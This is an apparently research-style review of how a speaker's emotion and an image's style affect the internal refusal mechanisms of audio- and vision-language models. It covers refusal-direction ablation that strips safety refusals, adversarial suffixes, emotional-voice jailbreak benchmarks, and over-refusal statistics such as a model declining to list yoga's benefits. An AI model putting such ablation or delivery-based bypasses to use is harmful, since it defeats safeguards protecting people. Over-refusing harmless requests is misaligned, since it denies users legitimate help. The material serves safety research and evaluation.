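# Emotion, Tone of Voice and Image Style in the Internal Representations That Govern Refusal

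## How sound and images enter a language model, and how refusal is represented inside it

Language models that accept speech and images receive a speaker's pitch, speed and loudness along with the words, and a picture's style along with its subject. Developers train these models to decline requests for harmful help, a behaviour called refusal. Since 2024, researchers have tied refusal in text-only chat models to measurable patterns in the models' internal activity. More recently, they have studied whether tone of voice or image style alters those patterns, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

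A matched-text comparison tests whether a model responds differently to the same words when they are delivered differently. For example, one speaker might record a request for advice on getting into a neighbour's house unnoticed, first calmly and then in panic, using the same words both times. Both recordings go to an audio-language model, which is a language model joined to a component that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can process alongside text. If the model refuses the calm version and answers the panicked one, the wording can't be the cause, because only the delivery changed.

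The delivery could affect refusal at several points, or not at all. The component that processes sound might discard the panic, so that the language model can't distinguish the two recordings. The language model might instead represent the panic but not use it in refusal. The panic might lower the model's internal estimate of how harmful the request is, or it might leave that estimate unchanged and weaken the tendency to refuse. A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which of these happened, because retraining the sound component does little to fix a fault in later layers.

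Panic in a voice is a paralinguistic cue, meaning information in how someone speaks, apart from the words, such as emotion, pitch, loudness, speed or voice quality. Researchers often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Panic is low in valence and high in arousal, boredom is low in both, and delight is high in both.

### From waveform or image to the first word of the answer

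An audio-language model typically has three parts: an encoder that converts raw audio into a sequence of vectors, a language model, and a connector between them (*PAL*, 2025). The connector is commonly a projector, which maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. The language model then processes audio and text vectors as one sequence.

*FireRedAudio* (2026) documents such a path in enough detail to follow a three-second recording through it. The recording arrives as 48,000 measurements, 16,000 per second. These are first converted into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, with 100 frames per second, or 300 in all. The encoder, which starts from the weights of the speech-recognition network Whisper-large-v3, reduces the 300 frames to 150 vectors. An adapter, which serves as the projector, compresses the sequence again to 12.5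 vectors per second. The language model therefore gets 37 or 38 vectors, each covering about 80 milliseconds. The spectrogram contains pitch and loudness, but whether panic in the voice survives the encoder and adapter depends on what training rewarded, and training a network to transcribe speech gives little direct reward for preserving it.

Some designs also give the language model a transcript. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) studied one of these, DeSTA2.5-Audio, which feeds an unmodified text model both audio vectors and a transcript from a speech recogniser. The transcripts of the calm and panicked recordings should be identical, so only the audio vectors can convey the panic.

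Images follow a similar path. The encoder-based model in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, runs them through a 27-layer vision network called SigLIP 2, pools the outputs in groups of four and projects the result. Each vector that reaches the language model covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 640 by 480 image becomes 300 vectors.

That study also trained a version with no encoder, adapting the front end of Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified. Pixel patches get position information, normalisation and a linear projection, then go straight into the language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this idea through Fuyu in 2023, EVE in 2024 and NEO in 2025. For speech, *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) introduced Mel-LLM, which projects pieces of the spectrogram directly into the language model. Mel-LLM did better on paralinguistic tasks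 than on spoken questions that demand knowledge, where models with a pretrained encoder kept an advantage. In designs like these, almost nothing processes the input before it reaches the language model, so any loss of emotional information has to happen inside the model.

*PAL* proposes a different way to save computation. In attention, each position in a sequence draws on others by comparing its query with their keys and taking in a weighted mix of their values. In *PAL*, audio vectors supply keys and values but no queries, and they skip the rest of each layer. A vocal cue can therefore affect the answer only through what the text positions take in from it.

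Inside the language model, every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. With x for the vector at one position and l for the layer, a layer does two things:

x̃(l) = x(l) + Attention(x(l) at this position and all earlier ones)

x(l+1) = x̃(l) + MLP(x̃(l))

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. It then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

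Attention is thus the only operation that moves information between positions. Chat software wraps a request in a template that puts a few fixed tokens between the user's words and the answer. Panic in the recording can change the first word of the answer only if attention carries information about it, directly or in stages, from the audio positions to the last of those tokens.

### Finding a property is not the same as finding its use

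Researchers usually look for such a trace with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether a property can be read from them. If a probe can distinguish calm recordings from panicked ones at layer 10, that layer's activations contain the distinction, but later layers may not use it. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and each component reads only some directions in it, so the trace of panic may lie along directions that play no part in refusal. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that accompanies the property, such as the length of the clip.

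To test whether a model uses a representation when it refuses, researchers have to change the representation and see whether refusals change too. Directional ablation removes the component of the activations that lies along a given direction. If refusals drop, they depended on that component. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, and if refusals appear, the vector is enough to produce them. Both tests can mislead, because a later layer may compensate for what ablation removed, and a model may respond strongly to an added vector that no real voice would ever produce.

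Information can be easy to decode at a layer where removing it has little effect on refusal. Foo and Lee found that the contrast between harmful and benign spoken requests was almost perfectly decodable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model with 28 language-model layers. Yet removing the contrast at that layer shifted the model's lean toward refusal by only about a seventieth as much as removing it at layer 16.

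### The refusal direction

The intervention that most later work builds on comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

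This difference-in-means gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and template position. To choose among them the researchers used further prompts, 32 of each kind, and kept the vector that best suppressed refusal on removal and best induced it on addition while changing little else. That vector is the refusal direction. Write u for r divided by its own length, which gives a vector of length 1. The two interventions are then

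addition: x′ = x + r

ablation: x′ = x − (u · x) u

where u · x is the projection, a single number for how far x extends along the direction. Arditi and colleagues made the addition at one layer, the layer r came from, and at all token positions. They applied ablation at every layer and every position, so that the model could never represent the direction at all.

In a two-dimensional example where harmful prompts average (4, 4) and harmless ones average (1, 0), the difference r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing r by 5 gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). A projection onto u is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so the harmful average projects to 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6 and the harmless average to 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

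| Invented activation | Coordinates | Projection on u |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, calm voice | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| The same request after ablation | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| Harmless request | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| The harmless request after adding r | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Harmful request, panicked voice, case A | (4.4, 4.2) | 6.0 |
| Harmful request, panicked voice, case B | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

Ablation subtracts 6.0 times u, or (3.6, 4.8), which leaves no component along the direction. The result isn't a typical harmless activation, because those have a component of 0.6 along it. Ablation also shortens the vector from 6.7 to 3, so Foo and Lee rescale the result to the original length. This rules out the shorter length as the cause of any effect.

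In case A, panic moves the activation by (−1.6, 1.2), at right angles to u, so the refusal projection stays at 6.0 even though a probe could easily detect the shift. In case B, panic moves the activation by (−2, −1), and the projection falls by a third, to 4.0. Much of the research on emotion and refusal in effect tests which case a real model resembles.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating the refusal direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions more often. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Ablation left the models' other abilities mostly intact.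 When the researchers built it into the weights of Llama-3 70B, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell from 61.8 to 59.5.

The effect of an added refusal vector passes through later layers before it reaches the output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this process in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Roughly a tenth of the connections between components were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect. The vector worked mainly by changing attention's values (what it copies) rather than its scores (which tokens it copies from). When the researchers froze all attention scores, steering lost under 9 percent of its performance.

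An input can also weaken refusal by redirecting the model's attention. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of text that defeats refusal, in Qwen 1.8B. They found that it drew the attention of important heads away from the harmful instruction, and the refusal direction was then barely active. This result covers only one suffix in one small model, but it means that a steering experiment doesn't necessarily reproduce the effect of a panicked voice, which could also work by redirecting attention.

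### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues chose the name "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does. They allowed that it might represent harm or danger, or might not match any simple label.

Part of the difficulty is that the difference between two averages contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, and researchers usually draw the harmful and harmless sets from separate collections. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should trigger a refusal. Directions from 64 such pairs steered Qwen3-4B more strongly than directions from separately sourced sets. The same problem applies to sound. If the harmful clips in a dataset sounded tenser than the benign ones, the direction would partly encode tension, and an experiment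 on emotion would then show an effect created by the choice of clips.

The choice of which prompts to contrast also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average of prompts the model answered from the average of prompts it refused, which sorts prompts by the model's behaviour instead of their content. Both methods sort most prompts the same way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

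They compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered with other harmful requests whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, the grouping followed behaviour, so a harmful request that the model accepted now sat with the harmless ones it accepted. Each position yields a direction of its own, and in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, Zhao and colleagues report. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

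Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This meant the model had to use an agreeable-sounding word to judge a request harmful. With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' online post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers replied that their refusal direction mostly elicits refusal words and may produce refusal in a shallow way. The objection limits what we can conclude about refusal, but the test is still evidence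 of a distinct harmfulness signal, since only the harmfulness direction changed the verdict.

The panicked recording might suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal high, a possibility that a single direction would hide. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past safety training. They turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, which on Qwen2 caught 75 percent of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, against 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the two signals move together. A repair could use the harmfulness signal if emotional delivery works like those jailbreaks, but not if delivery lowers that signal itself.

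### How many directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced averaging with optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it on harmless prompts left the model's answers unchanged. Removing the optimised direction had a smaller side effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 2B scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA unmodified, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed, and 51.4 with the optimised one removed.

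A concept cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more, and in a refusal cone every mixture controls refusal. Using the same procedure, the researchers found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions increased, the weakest directions in the cone lost much of their effect, and in smaller models this happened at fewer dimensions.

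Their other finding, that directions orthogonal at one layer can interact in later layers, undercuts case A in the table. When they ablated a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, the presence of the difference-in-means direction also fell in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. All of them came from optimising toward the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

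Steering with different refusal directions has surprisingly similar effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts along nearly the same curve, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Ablation showed clearer differences between the kinds. Removing the safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, but models still declined 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the non-safety categories.

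Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control over it, by both addition and ablation, improves with each added direction up to t and then levels off. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but five were too few for refusals that follow an instruction to turn down every request. For these instructed refusals, ablation failed in Llama, and in Qwen it made the answers less coherent before it gave reliable control.

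The researchers derived the safety directions by contrasting prompts and the general ones by contrasting finished responses, so the difference in method may account for some of the gap. However, ablating the safety directions did little to reduce instructed refusal, and that result doesn't depend on how they derived the general directions. The comparison also covers only two models, which is a small sample.

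The 2024 picture therefore remains useful in practice for safety refusals in models of this size, but negative results need careful interpretation. If a panicked voice leaves the projection on one refusal direction unchanged, it may still have changed the projection on another direction in the cone, the harmfulness signal, or something that affects refusal only several layers later.

### The first-token refusal margin

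Experiments on emotion need a measure of refusal that is cheap and finer than yes or no. Chat models tend to open refusals with a handful of stock words, so the logits for the first output token already reveal which way the answer is leaning. Arditi and colleagues used this to screen prompts, taking the log-odds of refusal openers against every other token. Foo and Lee's version, the first-token refusal margin G, sets refusal openers against compliance openers only:

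G = log Σ exp(z(t)) over refusal openers t − log Σ exp(z(t)) over compliance openers t

Here z(t) is the logit of token t. The refusal list contains openers such as "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and the compliance list contains openers such as "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and "To". A higher G means a stronger lean toward refusal. For example, if the lists held only four tokens, with logits of 4 for "I", 3 for "Sorry", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Here", the two terms would be 4.31 and 2.31. G would then be 2, making the refusal openers together e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the compliance openers. On harmful spoken requests, Foo and Lee measured an average G of 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of a refusal opener.

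The value depends on the word lists. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the same kind of formula with "won't" and "unable" on one side and "Step" and "Let's" on the other, so its numbers can't be compared directly with Foo and Lee's.

G also doesn't measure the rest of the answer. A model can start to comply and then decline, or it can stop refusing and still produce nothing harmful. Foo and Lee compared the sign of G with verdicts on 180 complete answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, the only model they checked this way. The sign matched the verdict for 81 percent of all answers and for 97 percent of those where G was above 3 or below -3. It matched for only 70 percent of the answers to harmful requests after ablation, where G was near zero. Across models, ablations that moved G by similar amounts turned between 0 and 75 percent of refusals into harmful answers.

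Sympathetic answers to emotional speech could also be mistaken for refusals, because "I'm" and "Sorry" count toward refusal. A model answering a frightened caller might well open with "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then help. No compliant answer in Foo and Lee's stored outputs began with "I", but their prompts were read plainly by a synthetic voice, so this check provides little evidence about sympathetic openings. In reasoning models, the first token is also a problem because it begins a chain of thought, not the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such chains disrupt simple steering, and it takes refusal directions at both the end of the instruction and the end of the thinking.

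For these reasons, G works best alongside judgments of full answers to both harmful and harmless requests. Over-refusal is failing to give a substantive answer to a harmless request, and the benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests for which this happens. The balanced refusal score is half of (1 + refusal rate on harmful requests − benign refusal rate). A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones scores 0.9. A model that refuses every request scores 0.5, as does one that refuses none.

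## Measuring whether the speaker's emotion changes refusal

Before researchers look for the effect of a panicked voice inside a model, they need to know whether the voice changes the model's answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, using the same text spoken with different emotions. They found a large effect in a few models and, in several others, differences small enough to be due to chance.

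### Building the test

Feng and colleagues started from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. They used the speech synthesiser CosyVoice 2 to voice each request neutrally and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This produced 16 clips per request, or 8,320 in all. To set the emotion, they gave the synthesiser reference clips from CREMA-D, a set of actors' recordings labelled for emotion and intensity, and kept the speaker's characteristics fixed.

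Speech synthesisers don't always produce the intended emotion, so people have to check the clips. Feng and colleagues used only annotators who had labelled CREMA-D clips with at least 95 percent accuracy in a trial. At least three annotators judged each synthesised clip. The researchers kept the clip only if all of them agreed on its emotion and intensity, and otherwise synthesised it again.

The annotators also checked that the words were right, because a model may mishear a shouted request and give a harmless answer for that reason alone. For *VoxSafeBench*, a benchmark of how speech models handle safety, fairness and privacy, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also transcribed every synthesised clip with a speech recogniser and discarded any with a word error rate above 5 percent. They then had three adults record the scripts for several tasks, including the one on emotion, and the results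 changed by about 3 percentage points at most. Synthetic speech therefore seems an acceptable substitute for human recordings, at least for those tasks.

Even when the words and the speaker stay the same, pitch, speed and loudness can change together. In Feng and colleagues' data, the disgusted clips last 8.35 seconds on average and the neutral ones 7.41, so the disgusted speech is also slower. A difference in refusal between the two could come from speed alone. The test measures the effect of the whole delivery, and separating the effects of pitch, speed and loudness requires more clips in which only one of them changes at a time.

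### Counting refusals and judging content

Feng and colleagues scored every answer in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers that contain none of the stock refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share that GPT-4o classified as both following the harmful request and providing harmful information.

The non-refusal rate and the unsafe rate can move in opposite directions. In SALMONN 7B, an angry voice led to fewer refusals (the non-refusal rate rose from 82.7 to 91.3 percent) but also to fewer answers that gave harmful help (the unsafe rate fell from 34.2 to 22.3 percent). Confused or off-topic answers would produce this pattern. In Qwen2-Audio, the neutral voice had the highest non-refusal rate of the six deliveries, while the sad voice had the highest unsafe rate. In SALMONN 13B, the unsafe rate for the disgusted voice (81.0 percent) was higher than the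 non-refusal rate (75.8 percent), so at least 5 percent of the answers contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

A study of emotion and refusal needs both a phrase count, which is closer to what the refusal direction controls, and a content judge, which is closer to what a developer worries about. Judges make mistakes too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark of requests to wearable assistants, reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority view of three people on whether an answer was unsafe for 93.8 percent of 225 answers. If a judge wrongly flags even 1 percent of safe answers, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to do so 1 percent of the time. Several of the rates that Feng and colleagues measured are about that low.

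The test must also include harmless requests, because otherwise a delivery that makes a model refuse everything would look like an improvement in safety. Counting refusal phrases works poorly on these requests, since a model can fail to help without refusing. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of emotional wording in text, gives an example in which a model answered a harmless question with only reassurance after the user added an expression of emotion. The judge therefore has to decide whether each answer has any substance.

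### Ten models and six emotions

Feng and colleagues tested eight open models and two of Google's Gemini models, all released before 2026. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token. The table gives each model's unsafe rate for written requests, for a neutral voice, and for the non-neutral emotion with the highest rate. It shows this last rate averaged over intensities, then at each intensity.

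| Model | Text | Neutral voice | Worst emotion, average | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96% | 0.19% | Sad, 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88% | 0.38% | Fearful, 1.03% | 1.15% | 1.35% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31% | 1.54% | Sad, 2.76% | 2.31% | 3.46% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12% | 1.73% | Disgusted, 3.14% | 2.69% | 3.27% | 3.46% |
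| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35% | 3.08% | Disgusted, 4.81% | 3.27% | 6.15% | 5.00% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15% | 3.27% | Angry, 8.01% | 3.46% | 3.65% | 16.92% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04% | 17.50% | Sad, 16.35% | 15.58% | 17.69% | 15.77% |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65% | 34.23% | Happy, 32.18% | 34.62% | 29.04% | 32.88% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19% | 64.04% | Angry, 71.79% | 70.96% | 74.23% | 70.19% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46% | 72.88% | Disgusted, 81.03% | 88.08% | 72.31% | 82.69% |

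The differences between models are far larger than the differences between emotions. Four models often gave harmful help in every tone of voice, and the other six rarely did in any. No emotion had the highest unsafe rate in every model, and in SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B the neutral tone had the highest. With six tones and ten models, neutral would have the highest rate in one or two of them even if emotion had no effect.

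MiniCPM-o-2.6 has the clearest problem among the safer models. Its unsafe rate was 3.27 percent for the neutral voice and 8.01 percent for the angry one, averaged over intensities. Nearly all of the increase came from high-intensity anger, which produced 88 unsafe answers out of 520, compared with 17 for neutral, 18 for low anger and 19 for medium. The non-refusal rate rose much more, from 5.2 percent for neutral to 23.7 percent for the same average over anger intensities, so the judge found no harmful help in many of the added non-refusals.

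Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.4 percent for every emotion, with about 21 unsafe answers in 8,320. This is reassuring about its behaviour on these requests but reveals little about what happens inside the model. According to Foo and Lee's measurements, the model favours refusal so strongly at the first token that it would still refuse if emotion halved the margin.

The speaker's delivery has more room to change whether a model refuses when the request is near the boundary between answering and refusing. AdvBench's requests are blatant, and a model's near-perfect record on them may not carry over to subtler ones. *Safety for Whom?* gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni everyday requests with less obvious harms, together with video from a wearable camera, and found unsafe answers to about 70 percent of them. It also defines unsafe more loosely, counting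 some failed answers, but that can't explain much of the gap from the AdvBench results.

### Is medium intensity the worst?

Feng and colleagues expected stronger emotion to pose more risk, but they concluded that medium intensity often poses the most. They suggested that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, natural speech than to exaggerated speech. Their figures support this only weakly.

Medium intensity has the highest unsafe rate in five of the ten models, low intensity in two and high intensity in two. Qwen2.5-Omni has the same rate at all three. If each level were equally likely to have the highest rate, medium would still have it in five or more of the other nine models about 14 percent of the time. In one of the five, DeSTA2.5-Audio, the difference is a single request, with seven unsafe answers at medium intensity and six at low.

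The unsafe rate varied most with intensity in SALMONN 13B (by 15.8 points), MiniCPM-o-2.6 (13.5 points) and SALMONN 7B (5.6 points). Medium intensity was the safest level in both SALMONN models, while high intensity accounted for nearly all of the effect in MiniCPM-o-2.6. The comparison covers only one emotion per model, the one that Feng and colleagues had already identified as its worst apart from neutral. Intensity seems to matter a great deal in some models, but its effect does not seem to follow the same pattern across them.

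### How much of this could be chance

Each rate comes from a limited set of requests, and another 520 would give somewhat different numbers. For two independent samples with rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 17 of 520 neutral clips and 125 of 1,560 angry ones. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 6.8. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 8 of 520 neutral clips and 43 of 1,560 sad ones. The difference is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.68. Its interval, from −0.1 to 2.6, includes zero, so sadness may have had no effect on this model.

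These calculations treat the clips as independent, but each sad clip has a neutral twin with the same words, and some requests get an unsafe answer in any voice. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, takes this pairing into account. It sets aside every request with the same outcome in both voices and checks whether the rest split evenly between those that got an unsafe answer only in the sad voice and those that got one only in the neutral voice.

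At medium sadness, Qwen2-Audio gave 18 unsafe answers, against 8 for the neutral voice. The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests got unsafe answers in both voices, which only the results for individual requests can show. If all 8 requests are among the 18, then ten requests changed, all toward an unsafe answer, and a split that lopsided has a probability of about 0.002 if emotion has no effect. If the two groups don't overlap, then 26 requests changed, 18 toward an unsafe answer and 8 away from one, and the probability is about 0.08. For MiniCPM-o-2.6 at high anger, with 88 unsafe answers against 17, the probability is below one in a billion however much the groups overlap.

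*Safety for Whom?* shows how much precision pairing adds. It tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the same 290 requests in five synthetic voices that differed in apparent age and sex but not in emotion. The largest gap between two voices was 3.8 points, with a paired interval of 0.7 to 6.9, or 3.1 points either way. Treating the two voices as independent samples would widen the interval to about 7.4 points either way.

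That gap had an uncorrected p-value of 0.035 on McNemar's test. But five voices make ten pairs, and with ten comparisons, one will often look significant by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which raises it to 0.35 here. The same caution applies to Qwen2-Audio, where sadness stands out only because it had the highest rate of five emotions, and medium sadness only because it had the highest rate of three intensities.

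Statistical error also doesn't account for differences between test designs. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) found a far larger effect on Qwen2-Audio, which gave unsafe answers to 38 of 95 requests in a panicked voice, compared with 4 of 95 in a neutral one.

### Harmless requests

In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in 12 audio-language models. Their clips pair speech that sounds harmful with background sound that makes it harmless, such as the noise of an emergency response. They built 50 background scenes and wrote ten lines of speech for each, which gave 500 clips, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to reach 3,000. Four language models voted on whether each line was harmless in its scene. In a check on 50 clips, people judged 92.0 percent of the lines harmful without the background sound and 95.3 percent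 of the full clips harmless.

Over-refusal was common, ranging from 17.8 percent in Qwen2-Audio to 66.2 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Emotion changed it only slightly.

| Model | Neutral | Happy | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% |

The benchmark's description lists anger as the third emotion, but the published results are for fear. Both emotions raised over-refusal in the Gemini model and lowered it in Qwen3-Omni. If each rate is based on 500 clips and the samples are independent, the confidence interval around the largest gap, 5.3 points, is about 6 points either way. Pairing would narrow the interval. The shared backgrounds would probably widen it, because ten lines use each scene and refusal rates vary a lot by type of scene. The Gemini model refused 42.5 percent of the cooking clips and 85.0 percent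 of those from shows.

Yang and colleagues concluded that emotion, gender and speed had no consistent effect across models. They suggested that current models may not perceive fine details of a voice well enough for these traits to matter, which is a question about the models' internal representations. However, their clips have a drawback for studying emotion, because a model that ignores the background will refuse based on the words, whatever the tone. When the researchers added a written description of the background, average over-refusal fell in every model. Emotion could have a different effect on plainly harmless requests.

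Yang and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by taking the harmonic mean of how often a model refuses the harmful speech without its background and how often it answers the harmless clips. Models that do well on only one of these rates score lower on this measure than on the balanced refusal score, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. These studies don't yet allow either score to be computed for each emotion. Feng and colleagues tested only harmful requests and did not test either model in the table above.

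### Newer models

Published tests on more recent systems compare refusal in speech and text, but they do not directly measure the effect of the speaker's emotion. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested systems including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. On openly harmful requests with no jailbreak, they found that switching from text to speech did little to weaken refusal, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clean audio (92.1 percent) than in English text (82.5 percent). Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found a higher average unsafe rate in speech than in text for six of their ten models.

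Wang, Liu and colleagues tested emotion with harmless questions about dangerous tools, such as how to use a freshly sharpened knife, asked in a neutral or an angry voice. Here the right answer does depend on the voice, because the model should try to calm an angry speaker first. Gemini 3 Flash did best, acknowledging the anger in 20.0 percent of its answers, while GPT-4o-Audio never acknowledged it. Depending on the matched-text test, then, a model can score well either by ignoring the delivery or by responding to it. If the request itself is harmful, the model should refuse it in any voice.

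Developers tend to sort their own test results by subject. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-Live voice models, for example, lists scores by type of harm. On synthetic audio prompts about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and the older voice model 0.63. Such a breakdown can show an effect of emotion only if the test repeats the same prompts in different tones of voice.

Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, held the words fixed in tests of 28 audio systems, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni. The systems played call-centre agents and had to choose an action, such as processing a routine request or alerting someone. When the four leading systems recognised acute alarm in a caller's voice, such as panic, they went ahead with the routine action only 6 percent of the time. For quieter states such as confusion or resignation, the figure was 52 percent. Mangla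 grouped the emotions this way after seeing the data, so the contrast needs to be tested on new data. Still, it suggests that panic in a caller's voice has a substantial effect on which action the leading systems of 2026 choose. However, the callers were asking for ordinary services, so the study does not show whether a system that breaks routine to help a frightened caller would also relax its refusals for one who asks for something harmful.

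## Tracing vocal emotion from the encoder to the language model

Emotion barely changed over-refusal in *AOR-Bench*, possibly because the models didn't register the tone of voice at all. Mangla's call-centre tests suggest that the leading systems of 2026 do register it, since a caller's panic changed what those systems did. In open models, researchers can check by tracing an emotion from layer to layer. Most studies that do this find that acted emotion reaches the language model but then has little influence on the answer. Pain in a voice seems to fade much earlier.

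### How researchers follow a cue through the layers

The usual procedure starts by running labelled recordings through a frozen model and saving its activations. At each layer, the researchers average the vectors at the audio positions, which gives one vector h per clip. They then train a separate linear probe for each encoder layer, for the projector's output and for each language-model layer:

p = softmax(W h + b)

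Here W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax converts its scores into a probability for each emotion. Plotting the probe's accuracy on new clips against depth shows where the emotion is easy to read and where it becomes harder.

A probe can be accurate without detecting emotion in the voice. If one actor recorded most of the angry clips, the probe could do well by recognising the actor, so researchers test it on speakers absent from its training data. If the angry clips contain angry words, the probe could rely on the words, so in the best datasets, speakers say each sentence in every emotion. Researchers also retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If its accuracy doesn't then fall to chance, something is wrong with the test.

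A less obvious control is an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Peng and Nuchged (2026) used one in *Represented but Ignored*, a study of four audio-language models. A probe on the projector output of Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion in 88 percent of the actors' clips in CREMA-D, where guessing among four equally common emotions would give 25 percent. On the untrained copy, the probe still reached about 60 percent, probably because even random layers pass on coarse differences such as loudness. Training therefore accounts for about 28 of the 63 points above chance. Later layers could still use the information behind the other 35, so a trained model whose probe accuracy only matches its untrained copy's hasn't necessarily lost the emotion.

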